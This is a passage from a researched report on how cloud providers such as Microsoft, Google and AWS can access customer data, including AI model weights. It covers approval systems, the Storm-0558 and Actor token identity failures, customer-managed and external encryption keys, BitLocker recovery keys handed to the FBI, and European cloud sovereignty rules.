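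Ordinary Lockbox customers face a similar problem. The approver sees the support ticket, the scope of the request and its duration, but may not know whether the engineer needs the access. If a valuable training job is down, the approver also has a strong incentive to agree.

### Data Guardian

In Europe, Microsoft is adding a further check called Data Guardian, in which European residents oversee its engineers' remote access. The company introduced the idea in June 2025 in *Announcing comprehensive sovereign solutions empowering European organizations*. Under that initial plan, Microsoft's own staff in Europe would approve every remote connection by a Microsoft engineer to the systems that hold European customers' data, and monitor it in real time. Microsoft said Data Guardian would cover Azure, Microsoft 365 and all its other commercial cloud services.

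On 20 October 2026 Microsoft announced that it was rolling out the tool to customers in the European Union and the European Free Trade Association, which includes Norway and Switzerland. According to *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026), a European partner would now oversee the engineers' access.

Data Guardian's coverage is still incomplete. Frontier's *Microsoft Is Putting Borders Back in the Cloud* (2026) describes a phased rollout that applies only to "qualifying" remote access. A customer would need to know which of its services it already covers and what makes remote access qualify.

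An outside partner could be a stronger check than Microsoft's own employees, because Microsoft can't give orders to the partner's staff as it can to its own, though much depends on the contract between the two companies. It is unclear whether the partner replaces Microsoft's European staff or works alongside them. In the 2025 design, the overseers could presumably refuse a connection, since they had to approve it first. It is unclear whether the partner has this power, or whether any overseer can stop a session that has already begun. If the partner can only watch, it might report a malicious engineer only after the engineer has copied the data.

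The partner also needs enough expertise to understand what it sees. In one respect it may have less control than the Pentagon's escorts, who typed the commands themselves and could have refused to. Under Data Guardian, Microsoft's engineers log in remotely while someone else oversees them.

A second tool, the Production Touch Ledger, records the engineers' access in a tamper-evident log, so nobody can alter an entry without leaving a trace. Such logs typically give each entry a digital fingerprint calculated from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone changes the tenth entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one used to calculate the eleventh. Microsoft has sold a product with similar guarantees, Azure confidential ledger, since 2022. Customers can check mathematically that its records are unchanged, according to *Azure confidential ledger is now Generally Available!*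 (ShubhraS, 2022). It is unclear whether the Production Touch Ledger uses this product.

This protects entries already in the log, but it can't show that the log is complete. If Microsoft's software never recorded a connection, no fingerprint would be broken. Someone who controlled the entire log could also change an entry and recalculate all the later fingerprints, and nobody could detect the change from the log unless an outsider had kept a copy of one of the fingerprints that were replaced.

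It therefore matters who holds the log. Microsoft says that eligible customers can register to see Data Guardian logs, which suggests that Microsoft holds them and decides who qualifies. Microsoft's *Use transparency logs* describes an earlier programme that worked this way, in which Microsoft collected records of its engineers' access internally and sent advisories to approved customers. The European partner may also have a copy of the new log. If it does, and can compare the entries with the sessions it watched, it could catch omissions that customers would miss.

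### Whether approval restrains the provider

Approval systems limit what individual employees can do. A support engineer who wanted to steal a model from a Lockbox customer would normally need a plausible reason, approval under Microsoft's rules and the customer's consent. The engineer would have only a limited time and would leave a record. An access request would look suspicious if the customer had never asked for help, or if it covered far more data than the problem required.

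The same steps restrain Microsoft as a company much less. Microsoft writes the rules for granting rights, decides which requests involve customer data and sets the exceptions. If its management wanted to read a customer's files, it could change the rules or use software that never sends an access request. Customers might notice a new exception in the documentation, as they could have with the one for abuse investigations, which didn't need their approval. An approval system also doesn't stop an intruder who bypasses it, for example with a forged identity token.

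Cloud customers don't have to rely on providers' promises alone, because outside auditors examine the systems. Microsoft says its controls on access to customer data in its core online services follow NIST 800-53, a US government catalogue of security measures, and that SOC 2 audits validate them. In a SOC 2 audit, an independent firm checks whether a company's controls match its description of them. The more thorough version also tests whether the controls worked over a period of months.

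Secretly bypassing such controls would be risky. Several teams might have to cooperate, repeated audits could reveal it, and any employee involved could tell a reporter. Employees and contractors did talk to ProPublica about the escorts. A provider that lied to its auditors could also lose government contracts and large customers. Audits and logs therefore give good reason to believe that Microsoft and Google usually follow their own access rules.

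Audits are better at showing whether Microsoft follows its rules than whether those rules are strict enough. An auditor can confirm that Microsoft used the emergency exception as its policy allows, but the customer may want a narrower exception. The escort practice passed through the formal compliance system for years. Microsoft hired a firm, Kratos, to assess its compliance with the government's requirements, and demonstrated the escort process to the firm. ProPublica reported in August that Microsoft gave no such demonstrations directly to federal officials.

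Critics objected that Microsoft had chosen and paid its own assessor, Kratos. One former official compared this to a restaurant hiring its own health inspector. Kratos "vehemently" denied that it sold favourable results and said that an independent body accredits and audits it. Companies commonly pay their own auditors in both finance and security, so the payment doesn't show that Kratos did poor work. The larger failure was probably that the plan described unscreened staff without giving their location, and that the officials who approved it didn't find out where they were.

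Microsoft also argues that customers can lose security by limiting its staff's and systems' access. In an interview for *Sovereignty vs. security* (Zorz, 2026), its customer security officer, Roger Halbheer, said that customers who move their work out of the cloud lose some of the provider's ability to detect and stop attackers quickly. He recommended adding controls inside the cloud, such as customer-managed keys and access transparency. He also noted that governments almost everywhere, including in Europe, can compel providers.

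Halbheer has an interest in keeping customers on Azure, but his point about speed is fair. A company that worries more about hackers than about Microsoft may see an emergency exception as an advantage, since four days is a long time to wait for approval during an attack. An AI developer that competes with Microsoft or fears a secret government order may disagree. It could keep its weights encrypted with a key that Microsoft can't use, so that an engineer with emergency access would find only encrypted files.

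Lockbox doesn't restrict suspensions, because Microsoft can disable a subscription, as it did with the Israeli ministry's, without reading any data.

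## Two failures of Microsoft's identity system

In 2023 a hacking group linked to China forged Microsoft login tokens and read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. Two years later a Dutch researcher found a flaw that could have made him an administrator in almost any organisation's directory on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's systems would treat an outsider using either method as an authorised user, so no approval step would apply. Customer Lockbox, for example, requires the customer's consent only when a Microsoft engineer requests access.

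### How a cloud service recognises its customers

Microsoft's identity service for organisations is Entra ID, formerly Azure Active Directory. It keeps a directory for each tenant (one customer's separated share of the cloud), which lists the tenant's users, programs and administrators and what each may do. A normal login has four steps:

1. An employee logs in, and Entra ID checks the password and any second proof of identity.
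2. Entra ID issues a token that identifies the employee and the service it is for. It signs the token with a secret signing key.
3. The email or storage service checks the signature with a matching public key. It should also check that the token comes from the right identity system and the right tenant.
4. The service lets the employee do whatever that account allows.

Anyone who has the signing key can skip the first two steps and make a token for any user. Changing the user's password wouldn't stop this, because the service in step 3 doesn't check the password. A signing key can also make tokens for every customer whose services accept its signature, whereas an encryption key for stored data usually protects one customer's files.

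With a forged administrator's identity, an intruder could both steal an AI developer's data and disrupt its work, two risks that are usually separate. The intruder could copy the developer's checkpoints, delete them or shut down the GPUs. The provider's control plane would carry out these commands as if the developer had sent them.

### How Storm-0558 read government email

The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, broke into mailboxes on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, in May and June 2023. The fullest public account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US body of government and industry experts that investigated major cyber incidents. The board counted 503 personal accounts among the victims, in addition to the 22 organisations. The group read the mail of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and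 of Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts such as Hotmail. Two mistakes made this key far more powerful than it should have been.

First, the key still worked. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021 but postponed doing so. Microsoft replaced consumer signing keys by hand, and stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic alert for keys that were too old.

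Second, Exchange Online let a token signed with the consumer key open a government mailbox. At customers' request, Microsoft had begun publishing its consumer and business public keys in one place. But it hadn't properly updated the code that services used to check tokens, so some services couldn't tell the two kinds of key apart.

Together, these mistakes let the group access essentially any Exchange Online account. The group could also have used the key to access other applications that accepted it, including some from other companies. Microsoft said its logs showed that the group used the key only for email. Microsoft thought the group had chosen few targets to avoid detection.

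### Why most victims couldn't see the intrusion

The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security team had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", for unusual programs opening mailboxes. The alert went off on 16 June 2023, a month after the first known break-in. It had given false alarms before, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft that day.

The alert relied on a log called MailItemsAccessed, which then came only with a premium licence. Few if any other victims had one. Even a customer with the licence might have missed the signs, because the log was very large and few organisations studied it closely.

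Customers without the licence couldn't get the missing records afterwards either, because Microsoft hadn't collected them. Microsoft switched on the extra logging for known victims, but this captured only new activity. It first told the Commerce Department that the group had taken data on 21 June, and later found evidence of access from 6 June. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre couldn't verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity, because the British victims had no premium logs. The centre had also spent its first two days collecting victims' phones and other devices, because Microsoft's initial advice had led it to suspect that the group was stealing tokens from them.

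Microsoft realised on 26 June that someone was forging tokens. After it cancelled the key, it could trace the group well, because any new token signed with that key had to be forged. The group soon turned to phishing the same mailboxes, which suggests that it had lost its access. But only Microsoft had the records to identify most of the victims, so those victims depended on the company to tell them.

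### How the group got the key

Microsoft didn't know how Storm-0558 had obtained the key when the board finished its review in March 2024. The company had considered 46 hypotheses, including an insider who stole the key and a quantum computer that broke its encryption.

In September 2023 Microsoft said the group had most probably found the key in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved after a failure. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key, and told the board so in November. It corrected its public statement only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it.

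Microsoft still suspected a link to an earlier intrusion. In 2020 it bought a networking company, Affirmed Networks, and gave one of Affirmed's engineers access to Microsoft's corporate network from a device that Storm-0558 had already compromised. The group used that access in 2021 to look for documents about identity systems. This makes the link plausible, but Microsoft had no direct evidence that the group took the key then. It also remained unclear whether the group had stolen other keys.

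The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. It reached these conclusions partly by comparing Microsoft with other cloud providers, which had controls that Microsoft lacked.

### Tokens that let Microsoft's services act for users

In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a different weakness. Mollema explains in *One Token to rule them all* that Microsoft's services sometimes need to act for a user. For example, Exchange may have to look something up in the directory. For this, Microsoft used internal passes called Actor tokens, which let one service act as any user in a customer's tenant when it contacted another service.

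An older interface to Entra ID did not properly check which tenant such a token came from, so a token from Mollema's own test tenant could work in someone else's. He could have used it to act as a Global Administrator, the most powerful role in a customer's directory. Global Administrators can give themselves rights over everything the customer runs on Azure, which for an AI developer could include its GPU machines and stored weights.

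Customers had no setting that would have stopped this. Many use a feature called Conditional Access to restrict logins, for example to company laptops, but Actor tokens bypassed it. The tokens worked for 24 hours, and nobody could cancel them early.

Mollema thinks the flaw affected every tenant outside Microsoft's separate national clouds, such as the ones it runs for governments. He couldn't test those clouds, but they have their own signing keys, so a token from the public cloud probably wouldn't have worked there. Dividing customers among several signing keys can therefore limit the damage from a single failure.

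| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14 July | Mollema reported the flaw to Microsoft |
| 17 July | Microsoft repaired it worldwide |
| 6 August | Microsoft added further restrictions on Actor tokens |
| 4 September | Microsoft published a notice |
| 17 September | Mollema published his account |

Microsoft repaired the flaw in three days, which is fast for a service of this size. Customers waited seven weeks for the notice, which The Stack called "bare-bones". Companies normally delay publication until after a repair because early details can help attackers, but Microsoft had fixed the main problem by mid-July.

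### What the logs would have shown

An intruder who only read a customer's directory would have left no trace in that customer's logs, because Entra ID didn't log the creation of Actor tokens and the older interface didn't record individual requests in any log customers could normally use. The intruder could have seen users' personal details, security settings and some recovery keys for encrypted laptops.

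Changes to the directory usually did create a log entry, but it would have named a real administrator, as if that person had made the change. The entry would also have combined the administrator's username with the name of a Microsoft product, such as Exchange, which could reveal the intrusion. Mollema published a search that customers could run to find such entries, though some Microsoft products also produce them legitimately.

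Microsoft told Mollema that its internal records showed no abuse of the flaw. This is reassuring, since Microsoft can see activity that its customers can't. But it hasn't published the records, and customers have no log that could rule out that someone read their directory. Mollema tested the flaw only on tenants he had permission to use.

### Power that existed inside the system

In the first case, foreign spies used a stolen key, and in the second, a researcher found a flaw and reported it the same day, so neither shows Microsoft misusing its identity system. Microsoft never intended a consumer key to open government mailboxes or an Actor token to work in another customer's tenant.

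But Microsoft had some of this power by design. An identity provider needs signing keys, and whoever controls them can create tokens for the users they cover. Microsoft also designed Actor tokens to let its own services act as a customer's users, without logging each token. Mollema argues that this design should never have existed, even without the flaw that let the tokens work in other tenants.

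Microsoft can cut off a customer, and reach most stored data, without forging an identity. A forged identity would help disguise the access, because the customer's log could attribute it to one of the customer's own employees. A log of access by Microsoft's staff might show nothing, since no engineer would have requested access. There is no evidence that Microsoft has ever done this.

### What Microsoft has changed

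Microsoft's main response is the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme that it launched in November 2023. The programme's targets include the weaknesses that Storm-0558 exploited.

According to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), the company announced in September 2024 that it had moved its signing keys into hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign tokens without releasing the key. The system also replaces the keys automatically. These changes should make it much harder to copy a key or leave an old one in use, but an intruder who controlled the signing service might still be able to make it sign a false token. To reduce that risk, Microsoft has been moving the service to confidential computing.

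Microsoft has also replaced much of its applications' custom code for checking tokens with a standard version. The share of tokens covered was 73% in the first progress report, according to TechTarget, and more than 94% by November 2025, according to Microsoft.

| Measure | Earlier figure | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entra ID signing machines on confidential computing | – | About 95% | No new figure in the summary |
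| Entra ID tokens in Microsoft checked by standard code | 73% (2024) | Over 94% | No new figure in the summary |
| Credentials isolated so they can't cross between tenants or clouds | About 94% (April 2025) | About 98% | 98.7% |
| Automatic detections of suspicious activity | – | Over 250 | Over 350 |

The July figures come from Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026). The company's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) says that three of the programme's objectives have reached their target, three are nearly complete and 12 have made significant progress. The *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) listed 28 objectives, five of them nearly complete.

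These percentages are a poor guide to the remaining risk, because a rarely used interface might handle a tiny share of tokens and still give access to every directory. Practical 365, a publication for Microsoft administrators, pointed out that Mollema's flaw had gone unnoticed while the security programme was under way. Mollema complained that Microsoft hadn't said how many of its services still used Actor tokens.

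Microsoft aims to keep its security logs for at least two years. In November 2025, 72% of its services recorded security events in the standard format. This should help Microsoft investigate the next intrusion, but the 72% figure describes Microsoft's own logs and doesn't show how much a customer can see.

### How much customers can verify

Customers can check only a small part of this. Microsoft publishes its public keys, so anyone can see when it replaces them. Outsiders can't see where the matching private keys are stored, who can use them or whether someone has copied them. Microsoft also sets the programme's objectives and assesses its own progress.

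NIST, the US standards agency, found that several recent incidents combined weak protection of keys, overly broad trust between systems and poor checks on tokens, according to Biometric Update. The agency drafted recommendations with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The recommendations, which KPMG's *Cybersecurity* (2026) describes as voluntary, give customers no right to inspect a provider's key system.

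Microsoft now discloses more of the flaws it has already repaired. Cloud providers often didn't disclose such flaws if customers had nothing to install, a practice the review board criticised. Between January and November 2025, Microsoft published notices of 53 such flaws.

Microsoft published another advisory in August 2026, for an Entra ID flaw that could have let an outsider run code over the network without logging in. Security engineer Robert Fitzpatrick reported the flaw, and Microsoft repaired it on its own servers, according to Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Entra ID Flaw that Could Allow Remote Code Execution*. Early reports said that attackers had used the flaw. Cyber Security News' *Critical Microsoft Entra ID Vulnerability Enables Remote Code Execution Attacks* (2026) later corrected this after an update from Microsoft. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-69836* (2026) lists the flaw as not exploited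 and gives it the maximum severity score of 10.

Before the correction, Shane Barney, security chief at Keeper Security, told SC Media that customers still needed to check whether anyone had broken in. The correction makes that check less urgent, but customers had to rely on Microsoft for both the original warning and the correction.

In November 2026, a smaller breach involving Entra exposed administrators' email addresses and information about customers' tenants (Okunytė, 2026, *Microsoft admits hackers accessed customers' private data*). These details could help attackers send convincing phishing messages to the people with the most power over a customer's account.

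A checkpoint stored with a second provider protects an AI developer against a suspension. It would also survive an attack by someone posing as an Entra administrator, as long as logins to the second provider don't depend on Entra ID and the passwords and keys for it aren't stored in the developer's Azure account.

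## Customer-managed encryption keys at Google, AWS and Microsoft

Google, AWS and Microsoft all let customers keep an encryption key outside the provider's data centres and refuse requests to use it. Refusing stops the provider from decrypting stored files, including a model's saved weights, even if an intruder or a court wants to read them. It doesn't protect data that a running machine has already decrypted. Customers who lose the key also lose the data.

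### Envelope encryption

Cloud providers usually encrypt stored data with a *data key*, then encrypt that key with a *wrapping key*. This is called envelope encryption. The "customer-managed key" that providers advertise is normally the wrapping key.

Using two keys saves a lot of traffic because the storage system can send just the data key to the key service for decryption. A typical data key is 32 bytes long, while the trillion-parameter checkpoint from the earlier example takes up 14 TB. The wrapping key never has to leave the key service. One wrapping key can protect thousands of data keys, so a customer can block new access to a lot of data by disabling a single key.

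For an encrypted disk at AWS, the process has four steps, which the company sets out in AWS's *How Amazon EBS encryption works* and AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys*:

1. When the customer creates the disk, AWS's key service generates a data key and encrypts it with the wrapping key. AWS stores the encrypted data key with the disk's other details.
2. When the customer attaches the disk to a machine, the key service decrypts the data key and returns it.
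3. The server's Nitro hardware keeps the readable data key in memory and uses it to encrypt and decrypt everything that passes between the machine and the disk.
4. When the customer detaches the disk, AWS removes the data key from the hardware.

AWS needs the wrapping key only in the first two steps. A disk can stay attached for months without AWS needing the key again.

### Who controls the wrapping key

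Customers can choose among four arrangements. The provider has the powers listed in this table because it controls the hardware and software, but its contracts may forbid it to use them.

| Wrapping key | Who can use it | Who can copy it | Who can disable or destroy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's key | The provider's services | The provider, unless its hardware prevents this | The provider |
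| The customer's key in the provider's key service | People and services that the customer's policy allows, through the provider | Normally nobody, but a customer who imported the key may have the original | The customer or the provider |
| A key in hardware reserved for the customer | People and services on the customer's access list | The customer, as an encrypted backup | The customer, or the provider by shutting down or wiping the hardware |
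| An external key | The customer's own system, when the provider sends a request | The customer, if its system allows copying | The customer |

Microsoft explains in its guidance on key controls that copying a key and using it are separate risks. Hardware security modules protect wrapping keys from copying, but anyone who can get a module to decrypt a data key can read the data without seeing the wrapping key. A provider may therefore be able to read a customer's files even if, as it promises, it can't see the customer's key.

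Encryption with the provider's own key mainly protects against outsiders, such as someone who steals a disk. AWS uses its own key for encrypted disks unless the customer specifies another. A customer-managed key lets the customer decide who may use it, but AWS owns the hardware and enforces the policy. Customers can also generate a key themselves, import it and later delete AWS's copy. AWS's *External key stores* suggests that importing a key with a very short lifetime might give customers similar control to what they get with an external key, with fewer delays. The customer would still have to trust AWS to delete its copy.

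Managed HSM is Microsoft's service with reserved hardware, and AWS and Google have similar products. A Managed HSM customer holds a secret called the security domain, and nobody can decrypt a backup of the customer's keys without it. Microsoft says its operators cannot read the keys, even with physical access to the server.

However, Managed HSM relies on Entra ID, Microsoft's identity system, to recognise users. A Global Administrator can take control of the access list, but this doesn't let them copy the keys. An intruder who used Mollema's flaw to become a Global Administrator might therefore have been able to get permission to use a customer's keys.

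AWS says all its key options are equally secure and differ only in how they operate. This is reasonable if the threat is an outside hacker, but less convincing if the customer worries about AWS itself or a secret government order, because only an external key requires the customer's system to take part in each new decryption.

### External keys at the three providers

AWS launched its external key store in November 2022. When an AWS service needs a data key, AWS's key service sends a request to a proxy program that the customer provides. The proxy passes the request to the customer's key manager, which can be anywhere outside AWS, and returns the answer. The customer can refuse individual requests at the proxy or disconnect the proxy to refuse them all.

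Google's External Key Manager works much the same way, except that Google's partners supply the key managers. Microsoft's version became generally available in October 2026 (Singal, 2026, *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud offerings as data control concerns grow*). It extends Managed HSM, which forwards requests to hardware that the customer or a trusted partner operates.

AWS and Google both add a layer of encryption with their own keys before the customer's system adds the outer layer. The customer can therefore block decryption, but it cannot read its own files without the provider. Google Cloud warns that destroying Google's part of a key makes the data unreadable, even if the customer's part still exists.

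| | Google | AWS | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where customers can use it | Most regions | All regions with the key service, except Beijing and Ningxia | All public Azure regions when the preview began |
| Which services accept it | A published list | Services that accept customer-managed keys for symmetric encryption | Services that accept customer-managed keys from Managed HSM |
| Time allowed for an answer | "A reasonable timeframe" | 250 milliseconds | 250 milliseconds |
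| Limits of the guarantee | Google has no control over whether the external key is available | No service-level agreement | The guarantee ends where Azure calls the customer's proxy |

Google's list includes Vertex AI, its main AI service, along with virtual disks, Cloud Storage and Managed Lustre, a fast file system. AWS counted over 100 services when it launched its key store. AWS and Microsoft give general rules, so a developer would need to check each AI service it uses, including where that service puts temporary copies.

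The 250-millisecond limits come from companies that make compatible key managers. HyTrust's *KeyControl Vault and AWS XKS (HYOK) Limitations* gives the figure for AWS, and Securosys gives it for Azure. AWS also recommends a round trip of no more than 35 milliseconds. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in fibre, so a key manager that meets this recommendation could be at most 3,500 kilometres away, and in practice would have to be much closer.

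These delays hardly affect calculations on a GPU, because the machine doesn't request the wrapping key each time it reads from a disk. They could matter when a large job saves its work. If 10,000 workers each write a separate file at the same moment, and each file needs its own data key, the customer's key manager has to handle 10,000 requests. Storage services can reduce this number by reusing data keys.

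All three companies discourage most customers from using external keys. AWS says that the extra work and the risks to availability and speed will usually exceed "the perceived security benefits". Microsoft's *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview* recommends external keys only where regulations or contracts require them. Google advises customers who can't tolerate delays to use keys stored at Google.

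The warnings are credible, even though the providers have some interest in keeping customers on provider-run key services. AWS guarantees 99.999% availability for standard keys, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Few customers could run their own key manager that reliably, and a crashed training job couldn't restart while the key manager was down.

### Key Access Justifications

An external key is a weak check on the provider if the customer can't tell why the provider wants to use it. Microsoft acknowledges that, in external-key systems generally, the proxy may be unable to identify which cloud service made a request or verify that the service had permission. A customer that approves every valid-looking request gets a record of the key's use but does little to restrain the provider.

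Google tries to solve this with Key Access Justifications. Valente (2019) announced the feature for external keys in *Key Access Justifications*, and it now also works with keys stored at Google. Google's systems attach a reason code to each request to use a key, and the customer can set a policy to accept some reasons and refuse others. Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes* and *View and act on justifications* explain the main reasons and what happens if a customer refuses them.

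| Reason for the request | Effect of refusing |
|---|---|
| The customer's own work | The service becomes unavailable |
| Automatic operations, such as indexing and backups | The service becomes unavailable |
| A support ticket from the customer | Google's staff can't help with some tickets |
| Troubleshooting by Google | The service is less reliable and recovers less easily from outages |
| A review of security, fraud or compliance with Google's terms | Google can't decrypt stored data for the review |
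| A legal demand | Google can't decrypt stored data to meet the demand |

The last two effects follow from how the system works, while Google states the others itself. A customer could accept the first two reasons and refuse the rest, and its own work would normally continue. This choice goes further than Microsoft's Customer Lockbox, under which Microsoft doesn't ask the customer about legal demands. Google could still suspend an account if the customer refused a review.

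According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications*, this feature works only with Assured Workloads, Google's packages of controls for regulated customers. Some packages only log the reasons for key requests. Others let customers refuse requests, and Google's own key service enforces their policy. Only certain "sovereign" packages let an external key manager enforce it instead. Google names Fortanix and Thales as companies whose key managers may offer this.

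Even an external key manager has to rely on the reason that Google's software sends with each request. If the software labelled a legal demand as the customer's own work, the key manager would approve it. There is no public evidence that Google has done this, but the customer can't independently check most reasons. The customer could compare the requests with its own records, and might notice a burst of decryption when none of its programs were running.

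Google also has a catch-all code for times when an internal fault prevents it from giving a precise reason. The code can cover the customer's own work, automatic operations and some support access. Google recommends that customers accept the code to avoid outages, but a policy that accepts it could let through some support access even if it otherwise refuses such access. The code's description doesn't include legal demands or reviews of the customer's conduct.

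Google uses two further codes as warnings when, within the past seven days, one of its administrators has reset the customer organisation's most privileged account or Google has made an emergency access in the same project. These codes could alert a customer to someone using the customer's identity against it. But if the customer refused requests with these codes while it investigated, it would also stop its own service.

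According to a September 2025 version of Google Cloud's overview, the system did not cover disks built into the server, automatic restarts or operations on machine images (saved copies of a machine's disks and settings). AI developers often use built-in disks for temporary data because these disks are fast.

### Disabling a key at noon

Suppose the 10,000-GPU training job runs at AWS, and one customer-managed key encrypts all its disks and stored files. The job saved a checkpoint at 11:45 and is due to save another at 12:15. At noon the customer disables the key, perhaps because it suspects an intruder.

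AWS's key service starts refusing requests almost immediately, though the change may take a short time to reach all of AWS's systems. The rest of the job reacts more slowly.

| Part of the job | Just after noon | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Stored training data and old checkpoints | New reads that need the key fail | Unreadable until the customer enables the key again |
| A disk attached to a machine | Works normally | Works until it is detached, and then can't be attached again |
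| Data keys that a service has cached | Still work | Stop working when the cache expires or the customer deactivates the resource |
| Weights in GPU memory | Training continues | Readable to the program until it ends or the machine stops |
| The 12:15 checkpoint | Not yet due | Fails if it needs a new data key, but can be saved to an attached disk |

How long the job keeps running depends on how the customer set it up. A job that reads training data from storage as it runs could run out of data within minutes, while one with its data on an attached disk could continue for days. Some training programs stop when they can't save a checkpoint, and others record the error and continue.

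If the job continued and a server failed at 14:45, the job would have to return to its 11:45 checkpoint, losing three hours of work, or 30,000 GPU-hours. It couldn't read that checkpoint until the customer enabled the key again.

Disabling the key doesn't lock out an intruder who already controls one of the machines, because the program running there can still read the attached disks and the weights in memory. To lock the intruder out, the customer would also have to stop the machines and detach the disks, which ends the training run.

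Disconnecting an external key has the same effects, because AWS's systems hold readable data keys in that case too. An accidental failure of the customer's key manager would also have these effects, and the customer might not notice it for hours if nothing needed a new data key.

### Why the weights are readable during training

A computer normally has to decrypt numbers before it can calculate with them. If one of a model's weights is 0.5 and the input is 2, the program multiplies them and gets 1. The encrypted weight looks like a random number, and multiplying it by 2 gives a meaningless result. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted numbers, but it takes so much extra computing that it is generally impractical for training large models.

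Google makes the same point about its BigQuery database service, which has to decrypt data to analyse it. Key Access Justifications controls only whether stored data can be decrypted for use. A customer who approves a request to load a checkpoint can't limit what the machine then does with the weights. In a run like Meta's for Llama, which lasted at least 54 days, the weights are readable in memory most of the time.

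A customer-managed key does little to prevent a provider from reading a model while the provider is training it for the customer. During training, the secrecy of the weights depends on other safeguards, such as AWS's Nitro design or confidential computing.

Keys are much more useful for protecting copies that nobody is using, such as old checkpoints, backups and withdrawn models. A developer could give these a separate wrapping key and leave it disabled for months without affecting its current work. An intruder or engineer who reached the storage would then find only encrypted files. AWS lets customers choose a key for each resource, so they could reserve an external key for their most valuable archives.

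### The recovery keys Microsoft gave the FBI

A company that holds a customer's encryption keys can give them to the authorities. In January 2026 Forbes reported that Microsoft had given the FBI recovery keys for three laptops encrypted with BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows. It was the first known case of this kind, according to Gizmodo's *Microsoft Reportedly Turned Over BitLocker Encryption Keys to the FBI*.

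The FBI had seized the laptops in Guam while investigating fraud in a pandemic unemployment programme. It had a search warrant, and Microsoft supplied the BitLocker keys on 10 February 2025. Without them the FBI probably could not have read the encrypted data. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Shared BitLocker Keys With FBI, Raising Privacy Fears* cites a 2025 court document in which a forensic expert at ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, said the agency had no tools to break into devices encrypted with BitLocker.

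Microsoft could comply because it had copies of the keys. Windows 11 often encrypts the disk automatically when people set it up with a Microsoft account, and saves a 48-digit recovery key to that account, according to IT之家's *微软Win11测试新提醒* (2026). A Microsoft spokesperson told Forbes that customers are "in the best position to decide" how to manage their keys, but many owners may not realise that they have made this decision.

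Microsoft said it received about 20 requests for BitLocker keys a year and couldn't comply if the owner hadn't backed up the key to Microsoft's cloud. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft is Giving the FBI BitLocker Keys* (2026) reported that Microsoft helps the FBI decrypt a disk 20 times a year. Microsoft probably hands over fewer keys than that, since its figure counts all requests, including some it can't meet.

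Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, warned that anyone who broke into Microsoft's cloud or convincingly faked a police request could obtain the same copies. The risk therefore extends beyond warrants, especially after the failures in Microsoft's identity system.

The FBI already had the laptops' encrypted disks and needed only the recovery keys, which Microsoft was able to hand over. A cloud provider usually holds both the data and the means to decrypt it, but its key service is designed not to release the wrapping keys. This design protects customers less than it seems to, because a court can order the provider to decrypt the files and hand over the decrypted copies. Google's reason code for legal demands covers such cases.

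If the customer holds an external key and refuses a request to use it, an order to the provider, for example under the CLOUD Act, may yield only encrypted files. The government could then order a customer within its jurisdiction to decrypt them, but the customer would know about the demand and could contest it.

### Losing the key

If Microsoft doesn't hold a recovery key, it can't help the owner unlock the disk. In November 2026 the company was testing a reminder for people to save their BitLocker key before switching from a Microsoft account to a local one. Without the key, they could lose access to their disk after a firmware update or a motherboard replacement.

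Cloud customers face the same problem with far more data. Google says it can't recover data if a customer loses an external key, and AWS gives a similar warning. Microsoft goes further and warns that losing the key, the proxy or the connection makes data "irrecoverable". Losing the only copy of the key is permanent, but Microsoft's warning overstates the danger of a temporary failure, because the data should become readable again once the key manager is back.

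AWS waits 7 to 30 days before deleting a key held in its own service, according to ServiceNow's *Change the status of an AWS KMS Key*. Nobody can use the key during this time, but the customer can cancel the deletion. This gives the customer time to stop an intruder or angry employee who tries to destroy years of checkpoints by deleting one key. AWS can't create or delete keys held outside AWS, so customers who use them have to arrange their own backups and waiting period. Google's customers can let Google's key service send deletion requests to their external key manager, which is convenient but gives an intruder in their Google account another way to destroy the key.

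No key arrangement prevents a provider from stopping machines or deleting encrypted files. When Google suspended Railway, an external key would not have restored Railway's disks or network. Even if a suspended Google or AWS customer obtained its files encrypted under an external key, it would also need the provider's inner key to read them.

An AI developer can avoid this by using its own software to encrypt the copy it stores with its second provider and keeping the key outside both clouds, where more than one person can retrieve it.

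## Europe's sovereign clouds and the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

In June 2026 the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would require public bodies in the European Union to use cloud services with some protection against foreign control. The act would sort services into four levels. American companies could reach the first level and perhaps the second, but current American law would keep them out of the top two unless they worked through a European-controlled company. The upper levels address the risk that a foreign government has a service switched off, which an external encryption key can't prevent because it only stops others from reading data.

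### What the CLOUD Act covers

In 2013 American prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft argued that the warrant didn't apply abroad, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress reversed that result in March 2018 with the CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act). A provider under American jurisdiction must now hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores the data.

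Keeping files in Frankfurt doesn't protect them from American courts if an American company can retrieve them. The courts generally ask whether a company has the legal right or practical ability to obtain the data, so a parent company may well "control" what its European subsidiary holds.

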